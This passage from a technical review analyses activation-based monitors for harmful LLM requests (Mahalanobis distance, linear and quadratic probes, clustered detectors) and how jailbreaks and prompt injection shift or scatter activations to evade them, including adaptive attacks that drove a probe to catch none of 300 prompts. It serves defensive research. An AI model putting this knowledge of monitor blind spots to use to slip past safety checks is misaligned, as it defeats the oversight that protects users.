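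In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance of benign requests from their mean averages 4,096 and varies by about 90 from one request to the next. A harmful class whose mean is 3 standard deviations away adds only 9 to that average. The table assumes equal covariance and perfect estimates.

| Dimensions | Typical benign distance | AUROC of benign-only distance | AUROC of LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
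| 64 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

To match LDA in 4,096 dimensions, benign-only distance would need a gap of about 17 standard deviations.

### Harmful requests inside the benign cloud

A difference in spread helps benign-only distance detect harmful requests only if they vary more than benign ones, because they then tend to lie farther from the benign mean and get higher scores. If they vary less, they lie closer to the mean and look more typical than benign requests do.

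In the earlier example of 50 directions with equal means, distance from benign traffic has an AUROC of 0.998 when the harmful class has 2.3 times the benign variance. If the benign class has 2.3 times the harmful variance, the AUROC is 0.002, because harmful requests are then usually closer to the benign mean than benign requests are. QDA separates the classes equally well in both cases. A developer without harmful examples has no basis for deciding whether to flag long or short vectors, and flagging unusually typical requests would make little sense as a general policy.

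Small differences in variance have the same effect when they occur in many directions. Suppose the classes have equal means and harmful requests have 10% more variance in 2,000 of 4,096 directions. Distance from benign traffic then has an AUROC of about 0.94. If harmful requests instead have 10% less variance in those directions, the AUROC is about 0.05. If they vary more in some directions and less in others, the effects partly cancel.

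This weakness is relevant to real datasets such as AdvBench, whose prompts formed a tight cluster in Llorente-Saguer's measurements. A benign-only detector that uses mean pooling will also tend to flag short prompts, whatever they ask for.

### Mahalanobis distance against a supervised probe

Chen and colleagues compared benign-only detectors with a supervised linear probe on six instruction-tuned models. They took the activations from the end of the model's response, so the detectors scored whole exchanges.

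The safe set had about 206,000 examples per model. It combined mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following data with the safe parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and it included the model's refusals of HarmBench attacks. The unsafe set had about 314,000 examples from BeaverTails, ToxiGen and HarmBench, with the HarmBench examples pooled across eight attack methods. The detectors were fitted on four fifths of the safe set. The results are averages over the three unsafe sources.

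| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Linear probe AUROC | Mahalanobis detection at 5% false positives | Linear probe detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 | 0.972 | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.843 | 0.990 | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.983 | 64.1% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.982 | 26.4% | 87.6% |

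The gap in detection is much wider than the gap in AUROC. Even as the lenient first stage of a cascade, Mahalanobis distance would miss 36% to 74% of these unsafe exchanges. A poor covariance estimate is unlikely to be the cause, because there were about 40 safe training examples per dimension for the 8-billion-parameter models and more for the others.

The linear probe in the table has an advantage because it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, while the Mahalanobis detector uses raw activations. A linear probe on raw activations caught between 69% and 93% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. That still beats Mahalanobis distance on every model, but on Gemma the lead shrinks to 11 percentage points.

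On LLaMA3, the raw linear probe had an AUROC of 0.972. If the two classes were Gaussian with equal covariance, their means would be 2.7 standard deviations apart, and benign-only distance in 4,096 dimensions would have an AUROC of only about 0.52. It reached 0.913, so the unsafe activations lie farther out than such a mean shift can explain. This suggests that they vary more than safe ones in at least some directions. But the safe and unsafe examples come largely from different datasets, so topic and format could account for the extra variation.

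### A nonlinear probe on the same activations

Chen and colleagues also trained a two-layer MLP on the raw activations. It outperformed the raw linear probe by a small margin in AUROC, but sometimes by a large margin at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Model | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | Linear detection at 5% | MLP detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 92.8% | 96.6% |
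| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.979 | 74.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.985 | 0.992 | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.985 | 0.988 | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.961 | 0.969 | 75.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.959 | 0.975 | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The 16-percentage-point gains on LLaMA3 and Gemma are much larger than the one-point F1 gains on WildGuardMix. Unequal spread could produce this pattern, but so could a badly fitted linear probe. On LLaMA3, removing the constant b from the linear probe on sparse features lowered its detection rate from 90.5% to 69.3%. The paper's table shows whether the sparse-feature probes have this constant but not whether the raw probe does. Each figure for the raw probes also comes from a single training run with the better of two learning rates.

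### Splitting benign traffic into clusters

A single Gaussian is a crude description of benign traffic, which includes everything from algebra to small talk. The main proposal of Chen and colleagues is to compare each example only with similar safe examples, using a small number of features. Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, has four steps:

1. Convert each activation into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder.
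2. Group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.
3. Keep only the 25 to 400 features that are most often active in safe data.
4. Find the nearest cluster centre and add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept.

A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores an example by how badly those features reconstruct its activation. On most models it also fine-tunes the autoencoder slightly for each cluster. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

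| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Supervised linear probe on sparse features | 0.986 | 94% |

The Gaussian mixture describes safe data as 10 to 100 overlapping groups, each with its own mean and a diagonal covariance matrix. It did almost as well as the learned sparse method without using sparse features. Much of the improvement over Mahalanobis distance may therefore come from describing benign traffic as several groups.

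Using Mahalanobis distance within each cluster did not reliably improve detection. It lowered the AUROC of FreqMask-KM from 0.915 to 0.770 on Qwen3 but raised it slightly on Gemma. On most models, the strongest regularisation tested worked best, which suggests that the clusters had too few examples to estimate covariance well.

Clustering also showed a problem with using one threshold for all benign traffic. On LLaMA3, the threshold that gave FreqMask-KM a 5% false-positive rate was higher than every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. In 7 others, it was below the median safe score. Nearly all false alarms therefore came from a minority of clusters, while an unsafe example in one of the 71 clusters could score well above its safe neighbours and still fall below the threshold. This unequal spread within the benign class can raise the threshold even if harmful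 and benign requests have the same overall spread.

### Unfamiliar benign requests

A detector trained only on benign data measures unfamiliarity, and harmless requests can be unfamiliar too. Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on two benign datasets missing from its training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. When the test included these datasets, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector rated an unsafe example as more normal than a safe one more than half the time.

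Rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new benign ones, raised AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model and cut the false-positive rate on the new datasets to 4% or less. But the rescaled detector is no longer unsupervised. It used about 3,100 labeled unsafe examples, compared with the roughly 8,000 examples on which McKenzie and colleagues trained whole probes. It also had labeled examples from the same two benign datasets it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on a third.

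Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in models that accept images as well as text. They first fitted a Mahalanobis detector to 414 benign prompts, using a middle layer of LLaVA, an open model of this kind. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.994 against three collections of attacks, beating several purpose-built detectors. They treat this as evidence that the test was too easy, because all the benign prompts came from one dataset.

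They then examined JailDAM, an existing detector that learns to reconstruct benign inputs and flags any input it reconstructs badly. Adding medical image questions and plain text instructions to the benign test set reduced JailDAM's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.71. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar benign prompts, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so on average the detector rated the harmless medical questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

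A probe trained on labeled examples can learn which differences from benign traffic matter, but it may miss harmful requests unlike those examples, as Wang and colleagues' probes did on new datasets. The linear probe's 94% average above is best read as an upper limit for familiar kinds of harm. A detector trained only on benign traffic doesn't depend on labeled harmful examples, but it will still miss a new kind of harmful request that resembles benign traffic.

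### Contrastive scoring for vision-language models

Hua and colleagues propose comparing each prompt with both benign and malicious examples. Their Mahalanobis version takes the last prompt token's activation from a middle layer and passes it through a small neural network that reduces it to 256 values. They train this network to keep prompts from the same dataset together and to push the benign and malicious averages apart. They then fit a Gaussian to each dataset, with its own shrunk covariance matrix. The score is

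(distance to the nearest benign dataset) − (distance to the nearest malicious dataset)

The score uses unsquared distances and has no determinant term. It is not, in general, monotonically related to the true log-likelihood ratio when the clusters' covariance matrices have different determinants, although Hua and colleagues describe it that way. In 256 dimensions, if one cluster has 10% more variance than another in every direction, the missing terms differ by ½ × 256 × log 1.1, or about 12. For comparison, half the squared distance, which is the other part of the log-likelihood, has a standard deviation of about 11 among requests from a single Gaussian cluster. Leaving out the determinant therefore noticeably biases the score towards wide clusters.

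The detector nevertheless performed well, with an AUROC at the best layer of 0.986 on LLaVA, 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.962 on InternVL3. It was trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts, then tested on prompts from other datasets or, in one case, on a type of attack absent from training.

The thresholds transferred less well. Hua and colleagues set them on held-out training data, and on the same layers the detector flagged 15%, 24% and 17% of benign test prompts. They suggest setting them for a false-positive rate below 1% in deployment but don't report how many attacks the detector would catch at that rate.

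Their ablations help separate the effect of the covariance matrices from that of the neural network. They compared the Mahalanobis detector with a version that estimates no covariance and uses the distance to the 50th-nearest benign and malicious examples instead. The table gives AUROC for one layer of each model. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions with the most variance.

| Input | LLaVA, Mahalanobis | LLaVA, nearest neighbours | InternVL3, Mahalanobis | InternVL3, nearest neighbours |
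|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 values | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.810 | 0.846 |
| 256 PCA directions | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| 256 learned values | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.930 |

The input mattered more than the choice of distance, especially on InternVL3. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better after the learned projection but worse on the full activations, where each dataset had only 150 to 550 examples for estimating a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix. The study didn't test a shared covariance matrix, so it can't show whether separate matrices helped.

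Training on malicious examples improved detection. When Hua and colleagues added a second network to JailDAM, trained it on malicious prompts, and used the difference between the two networks' reconstruction errors, AUROC on their benchmark rose from 0.789 to 0.915.

The contrastive detector still needed relevant training examples. On conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, its accuracy was 11.2% when the training data contained no such conversations. Adding five to ten examples improved it dramatically. Because so few examples provide almost no information about a cluster's spread in 256 dimensions, the improvement must come mainly from learning where these attacks lie in that space.

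### Latent prototypes: a shared covariance at every layer

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2026) uses a single covariance matrix for safe and harmful prompts. At each layer, it computes each class's mean activation at the last prompt token, then converts a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two means into a probability of harm. It combines the layers with learned weights, using a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Each layer's detector is essentially LDA, although the published formula uses distances where LDA uses squared distances.

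The detector was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on eight datasets of harmful and safe prompts. Its average F1 was 88.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, 87.6% on Mistral 7B, 90.2% on OLMo2 7B and 86.0% on Qwen3 8B. WildGuard, a separate language model fine-tuned for moderation, scored 88.9%. On the WildGuardMix test prompts alone, the detector scored between 86.2% and 88.5%, similar to the linear and polynomial probes that Oldfield and colleagues trained on other models.

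Chrabąszcz and colleagues also replaced Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance, which makes the detector a version of the difference of means. The table gives average F1, in percent, on the harmful-prompt datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
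| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Accounting for covariance at the last layer added between 6 and 10 points, and using several layers added between 1 and 3 more. The first gain comes from cancelling correlated noise, as LDA did in the two-dimensional example, and not from modelling a difference in spread, because both classes share one covariance matrix. A linear monitor can get the same benefit, but a developer who saw Mahalanobis distance beat the difference of means by ten points could easily mistake the gain for evidence that linear monitors are inadequate.

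The detector was competitive when trained on as few as 1,000 prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that it flags about 1% of prompts in benign datasets.

### TrajGuard: separate covariances during the reply

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to plain QDA. It uses separate regularised covariance matrices for benign and malicious instructions and subtracts one squared distance from the other. It omits QDA's determinant terms, but these are constant at each layer, so the threshold absorbs them.

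TrajGuard applies this score to the reply as the model generates it. It smooths the score over the last eight tokens, averages it over eight layers and combines it with earlier values. If the result stays above the threshold for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and a language model classifies the content as harmful or not. Liu and colleagues estimated the two Gaussians from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. They tested the system on 12 kinds of jailbreak against four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

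With the full TrajGuard system running, the attacks succeeded 2% to 10% of the time on average, depending on the model attacked, compared with 52% to 75% without a defence. The full system includes a second stage, in which a language model makes the final decision. When Liu and colleagues removed that stage on Vicuna-7B, the false-positive rate on benign prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system.

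More than half of those benign prompts came from XSTest, which is harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The distance score triggered the second stage 0.47 times per XSTest prompt but 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt. The score is therefore a plausible first stage for a cascade but far too imprecise to block replies on its own. Liu and colleagues do not compare it with a linear score on the same activations, so TrajGuard's success does not show whether separate covariance matrices detect anything that a shared one would miss.

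## Do jailbreaks shift, tighten or scatter the activations a monitor reads?

A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that the model complies. The new wording can also move the average of the model's activations, pull them closer together or scatter them more widely, and these changes affect monitors differently. In published measurements the average usually moves, and in one study it moved so far that a good linear monitor caught none of the jailbroken prompts. Far fewer researchers have measured changes in spread.

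### A linear monitor fails when the mean moves

The developer sets the threshold t from benign traffic, so a jailbreak can't change it. If the scores of jailbroken requests are Gaussian with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, the earlier formula becomes

detection rate = Φ((m₁ − t)/s₁)

While the mean score m₁ is above the threshold t, the monitor catches more than half of the requests. Tightening the scores around the mean raises the detection rate towards 100%, and scattering them lowers it towards 50%. A jailbreak can push the rate below 50% only by moving the mean below the threshold.

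The table applies this to the earlier monitor, where benign requests have a standard deviation of 1, plain harmful requests have a mean of 3, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives.

| Jailbroken scores | s₁ = 0.5 | s₁ = 1 | s₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stays at 3 | 91% | 75% | 63% |
| Mean falls to 1 | 0.4% | 9% | 25% |

Scattering helps the monitor once the mean is below the threshold, because a wider spread puts more requests above the threshold. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the threshold rises to 3.09, which is slightly above the mean even for plain harmful requests.

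The rule about the mean assumes symmetric scores. If they are skewed, a few requests with very high scores can keep the mean above the threshold while most of the class falls below it, so the median matters instead.

A shift in the mean can also look like scatter. Suppose half of the harmful requests are plain, with a mean activation of 3, and half are jailbroken, with a mean activation of 1, and each half has a variance of 1. The combined class has a variance of 2. A researcher who measured only the combined class would report that the variance had doubled, although the jailbroken requests are no more scattered than the plain ones.

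### Quadratic monitors and Mahalanobis distance

A change in spread alone can make a quadratic monitor fail, unlike a linear one. In the earlier example of 50 directions with equal means, harmful requests had 2.3 times the variance of benign ones, and a monitor that flagged long vectors caught 97% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. If a jailbreak reduced the variance ratio to 1.5, the same monitor would catch 44%, and at a ratio of 1 it would catch 1%, no better than chance. If harmful requests were instead tighter than benign ones in the monitor's training data, a jailbreak that scattered them would defeat it.

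For a detector that uses distance from benign traffic, the average squared distance of a class is

average D₀² = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d + Δ²

where each r is a variance ratio relative to benign requests and Δ is the distance between the means in benign standard deviations. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, equal covariance and a Δ of 3, a jailbreak that moved the harmful mean all the way to the benign mean would lower the average only from 4,105 to 4,096, so the detector would lose little.

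Changes in spread affect the detector much more. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch about 98% of jailbroken requests if they had 10% more variance than benign ones in every direction, but practically none if they had 10% less.

A linear monitor's score changes only with the part of a shift that lies along its weights, whereas Mahalanobis distance can change with movement in any direction. A jailbreak that pushes activations far from those of both plain harmful and benign requests could therefore lower the linear score and raise the distance.

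### Requests too close to the benign mean

A detector that flags only requests far from the benign mean gives its lowest scores to requests near it, even though such requests are unusual in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all benign requests lie at a distance of about 64 from the mean, so one at a distance of 50 would be extremely unusual.

The distribution is densest at the mean, but there is very little volume near it. Moving outward, the volume grows much faster than the density falls, until the two balance at a distance of about √d from the mean. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell at that distance, called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes this to explain why some image models assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the images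 of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

Their remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. For a Gaussian with known mean and covariance, this means flagging whenever

½|d − D₀²| > ε

for a chosen limit ε. In the example of jailbroken requests with 10% less variance, a two-sided rule of this kind would catch about 98% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with practically none for the one-sided detector.

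Typicality is harder to test on real activations. If benign traffic has heavy tails, as in the earlier example, the shell becomes thick and activations close to the mean are no longer unusual. With mean pooling, long benign prompts would also tend to lie close to the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues designed their test mainly for batches of inputs, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs from general distributions.

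### A linear probe that caught none of the attacked prompts

The clearest evidence of a mean shift comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included linear probes on an early and a middle layer. The test used the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and a matched set of benign prompts. Each probe's threshold was set to flag 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions, but that rate did not hold on other benign prompts.

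The attacks were adaptive, meaning an automated search adjusted them to the safeguard they targeted. Three independent searches produced 300 attacked prompts for each probe.

| Measurement | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, plain harmful against benign | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| Plain harmful prompts flagged | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Attacked prompts flagged | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
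| Average change in score | −66.4 | −24.6 |

For the middle-layer probe, every attacked score fell below the threshold of −5.2, and the highest was −10.5. Scattering alone can't produce this result from Gaussian scores, because it would leave at least half of them above the threshold.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report the change in the mean but not in the spread. If the scores for plain harmful requests were Gaussian, a detection rate of 89% would put their mean 1.2 standard deviations above the threshold. If the attack left the spread unchanged, it would probably have to lower the mean by about four standard deviations to leave none of 300 scores above the threshold. A smaller drop in the mean could give the same count if the attack also narrowed the spread.

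Measuring the spread of the attacked scores would not by itself show how the rewording affects the activations, because the search kept only prompts that the probe did not flag. This selection lowers the mean score and narrows the spread even if the rewording has no systematic effect. For example, keeping only the lower half of a Gaussian lowers its mean by 0.8 standard deviations and reduces its standard deviation by 40%.

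But selection doesn't explain most of the shift here. In one set of runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed also scored 700 prompts from searches aimed at other safeguards or at the unprotected model. The middle-layer probe flagged only 30 of these, or about 4%, even though those searches hadn't filtered out prompts it would flag. The attacks therefore moved most prompts into the range of benign scores without being adjusted to this probe.

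### Why the same probe caught 48% on Llama-2

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. A probe retrained for that model flagged 48 of 100 attacked prompts. Extreme scattering would produce a rate near 50%, but this result alone doesn't establish that jailbreaks scatter activations in Llama-2-7b-chat and shift them in the other model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed offer a different explanation, that the attack was weaker on Llama-2 rather than the probe stronger. The search found a version that evaded the probe for 52 of the harmful requests and ran out of budget on the other 48. When the researchers attacked Llama-2 without any safeguard, they succeeded on only one of those 48, so the probe was mostly stopping attempts that would have failed anyway.

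The 100 scores come from both successful and failed evasions. Their combined variance would include the distance between the two groups, so it would be a poor measure of the spread of evasive prompts. To measure that spread, a researcher would have to separate prompts that both evade the monitor and obtain a harmful answer from those that don't.

Probes sometimes perform better than this. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), logistic regression probes on Llama-3-8B had a detection rate above 90% for the median type of ordinary jailbreak, at a 1% false-positive rate, despite having no jailbreaks in their training data. Difference-of-means probes did worse. So how much a jailbreak lowers a score depends on the model and the probe as well as the jailbreak. Bailey and colleagues also found that attacks optimised against monitors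 could evade both supervised probes and out-of-distribution detectors.

### Where jailbreak activations lie in each layer

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested another version of Vicuna-7B on 32,507 benign, harmful and jailbroken prompts, with jailbreaks from seven attack methods. It projected the last token's activation at each layer into a low-dimensional space, using a method that tries to preserve the distances between points.

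In the lower layers, jailbreak activations scattered widely outside the region that plain harmful prompts occupied. In the middle layers they lay closer to benign activations, and in the deeper layers they clustered and partly overlapped the harmful region. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations fell inside the harmful region. The shift was largest in the lower and middle layers, which include layers developers often choose for probes.

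Gao and colleagues combined seven jailbreak methods, which could explain the wide scatter in the lower layers. If each method moved activations to a different place, the combined class would be wide even if every method produced a tight cluster.

They also report that harmful and benign activations overlap in most layers and that no linear boundary separates them. Overlap in a projection is weak evidence that no such boundary exists, since classes that overlap there can be well separated in the full 4,096 dimensions. Alotaibi and Ahmed's linear probe separated plain harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.933 on a later version of the same model.

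Gao and colleagues also pushed the activations of plain harmful requests a set distance in random directions. The model refused more than 99% of these requests without a push, but far fewer once the push exceeded a certain distance. They conclude that refusal depends on activations staying within a closed "safety boundary" rather than on which side of a flat boundary they lie. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length r moves an activation only about r/64 along any fixed direction, so a linear monitor's score could stay almost the same while the model stopped refusing. But a large random push may also disrupt the model in other ways, so we can't tell from the fall in refusals where jailbreaks normally move activations.

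Other studies describe different paths through the layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks start near harmful prompts and move among benign ones in later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B that look harmless at layer 5 and harmful by layer 15. This second finding is weaker evidence because it relies on two-dimensional plots of 150 prompts per category. The studies also used different attacks, and a path found in one model may not occur in another.

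Jailbreaks can also remain separate from benign requests. For models that accept images, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that jailbroken, refused and benign inputs form three clearly separable groups. In the middle and deep layers, successful attacks moved further than refused ones along the direction associated with jailbreaks, while benign inputs stayed near zero. A linear monitor trained to detect that direction could catch such jailbreaks, even if one trained only on plain harmful requests missed them.

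### Tight within a type, scattered across types

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how each type of jailbreak shifts activations. They applied 26 types to 352 harmful requests and compared each request's activations with and without the jailbreak. For each effective type, they averaged the differences at the last token of the request, in a middle layer, to get one shift vector.

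In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the shift vectors for different types of jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In three of the models, the vectors pointed partly away from the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which would lower a linear monitor's mean score.

If all the vectors had equal length, these similarities would mean that a shift common to every jailbreak type made up about half to two thirds of their average squared length, and scatter between types made up the rest. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, plotted the shifts of individual prompts and found that they clustered by type. At least part of the scatter in a mixed collection of jailbreaks therefore comes from differences between the means of its types.

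The mix of jailbreaks in a test set can affect a monitor's detection rate as much as the properties of any one type. If the set contains only one type, the activations may cluster so tightly that the monitor catches nearly all of the prompts or nearly none. Adding more types would widen the class and bring the detection rate somewhere in between, even if the spread within each type stayed the same.

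Ball and colleagues found that the size of a jailbreak type's shift away from the harm direction did not predict its success rate. In Qwen 14B, one type lowered the harm signal relatively little but succeeded about 96% of the time. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks moved further towards the harmless average than failed ones, especially in Llama models. Both findings can hold because the second study compared successes with failures, while Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak types.

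Ball and colleagues also tested whether the shifts cause the jailbreaks to work. For jailbreaks that had succeeded, they subtracted the shift vectors of various jailbreak types from the model's activations. Across the four models, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%.

They then removed the harm component from each shift vector before subtracting it. With this change, 30% to 48% of the attacks succeeded in three of the models, but only 7% did in the fourth, MPT 7B. Lowering the harm signal is therefore important to the success of many jailbreaks, but it is not the only mechanism involved. A jailbreak that relies on another mechanism could get a harmful answer while its monitor score remained high.

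### Harmful evidence before the last token

A jailbreak can shift the last token's activation so that a monitor reading only that token misses a harmful request that is still detectable at earlier tokens. Doda (2026, *Before the Last Token*) trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreak wording around them. Each probe reduced the last token's activation to 64 weighted sums, so it could respond only to differences within a 64-dimensional part of the activation space.

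| Share flagged by the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests inside jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but false positives on XSTest's harmless questions were already high. Raising the number of weighted sums from 64 to 1,024 improved detection by about six percentage points on Llama and less than one on Mistral, but worsened it on OLMo3.

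Doda then measured the direction from the average benign activation to the average missed jailbreak. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in the 64-dimensional subspace that the probe could use. A random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space would have about 1.6% there, and even the harm direction in the training data had only 9% to 12.6%. The missed jailbreaks were therefore less visible to the probe than plain harmful prompts, by a factor of about 2.6 to 5, but not completely invisible.

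Some of this difference comes from how Doda selected the prompts. The missed jailbreaks were those the probe scored as benign, so they were bound to resemble benign prompts in the features the probe uses. The comparison shows where their mean lies but does not measure their spread.

The same probes could often detect the request at an earlier token. Doda located the original harmful request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks across the three models. In every case, the probe's score was above the threshold on the tokens of that request but had fallen below it by the last token. Using the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

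Doda got better results by modelling the sequence of activations over the user's message. The method reduces each activation to 64 values and fits one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to benign ones. Each model has two states and can switch between them from one token to the next. Each state is a Gaussian with its own mean and diagonal covariance matrix. A prompt's score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods per token. The method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

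The hidden Markov models allow the two classes to differ in spread, so some of the gain could come from a difference in covariance. But the models also use every token of the message, in order, so the gain may come entirely from the earlier tokens. Doda did not test a version with shared covariances.

### Evidence of scatter from prompt injection

The closest thing to a direct measurement of spread is for a related attack, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for a user. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token's activations for clean and injected inputs in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

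They drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations from each class at each layer and measured the shape of each sample with persistent homology, which links any two points closer than a chosen distance, then gradually increases that distance. The more scattered the points are, the larger the distance needed to join them into one connected group. In all six models, the average distance at which separate groups merged was larger for injected inputs, so the injected activations were more scattered.

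Linear classifiers still worked despite this scatter. Fay and colleagues also trained LDA on 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected activations from Mistral 7B, and its accuracy was at least 99.5% at all five layers they tested. Their own method was perfectly accurate, but it classified whole samples of thousands of activations, which is easier than classifying single inputs.

In the middle layers, the spread of activations also depended on how the model responded to the injected instruction. Activations varied along more directions than those for clean inputs when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, but were more compressed when it refused. This result gives some support to the idea of a "refusal region", whereas the Pythia experiment could not.

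These findings may not carry over to jailbreaks. An injected input contains a second task, so it is probably longer and more varied in content than a clean one, and either difference could increase the scatter. Fay and colleagues do not report how much the variance changed along the direction of a linear monitor, which the detection-rate formula requires.

### Testing a batch of requests

A quadratic monitor can flag a single activation as improbably far from a class mean. Detecting a change in the spread of the class requires a batch of requests, because a single request has no variance.

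A two-sample test compares a recent batch with a reference sample to check whether both could come from the same distribution. Unlike a probe, it needs no harmful examples. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes a general procedure for detecting changes in data by first reducing the number of dimensions and then applying such a test.

The main obstacle is dilution, because attacks make up a small share of ordinary traffic. Suppose they have the benign mean and r times the benign variance along some direction, and they make up a share π of the batch. The variance of the whole batch, relative to benign traffic, is

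1 + π(r − 1)

With r = 2.3 and a share of 1%, the batch's variance rises by only 1.3%. The table gives the number of requests needed to detect the change 80% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per batch, if activations are Gaussian and the benign variance is known. The last column is for the case where the same difference occurs independently in 50 directions that the developer has already identified.

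| Share of attacks in the batch | One direction | 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 26 | 1 |
| 10% | about 1,300 | about 40 |
| 1% | about 120,000 | about 2,600 |
| 0.01% | about 1.2 billion | about 24 million |

A test on all traffic would be impractical at the rate in the earlier deployment example, 10 harmful requests per 100,000, unless the difference in spread were very large. Grouping requests by account would help, since someone trying many jailbreaks may send a batch of mostly attacks. A test on that account could need only dozens of requests.

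*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies this approach to a model's activations. The method needs only an attack-free reference sample and identifies the features in which the batch differs from it. On a public collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

The features separated the jailbreaks into two groups at nearly right angles to each other, one with elaborate scaffolding around the request and one with direct prompts. The same division appeared in benign data, so it probably reflects the format of a prompt more than its harmfulness. A mixed set of jailbreaks can also look scattered because its groups have different means.

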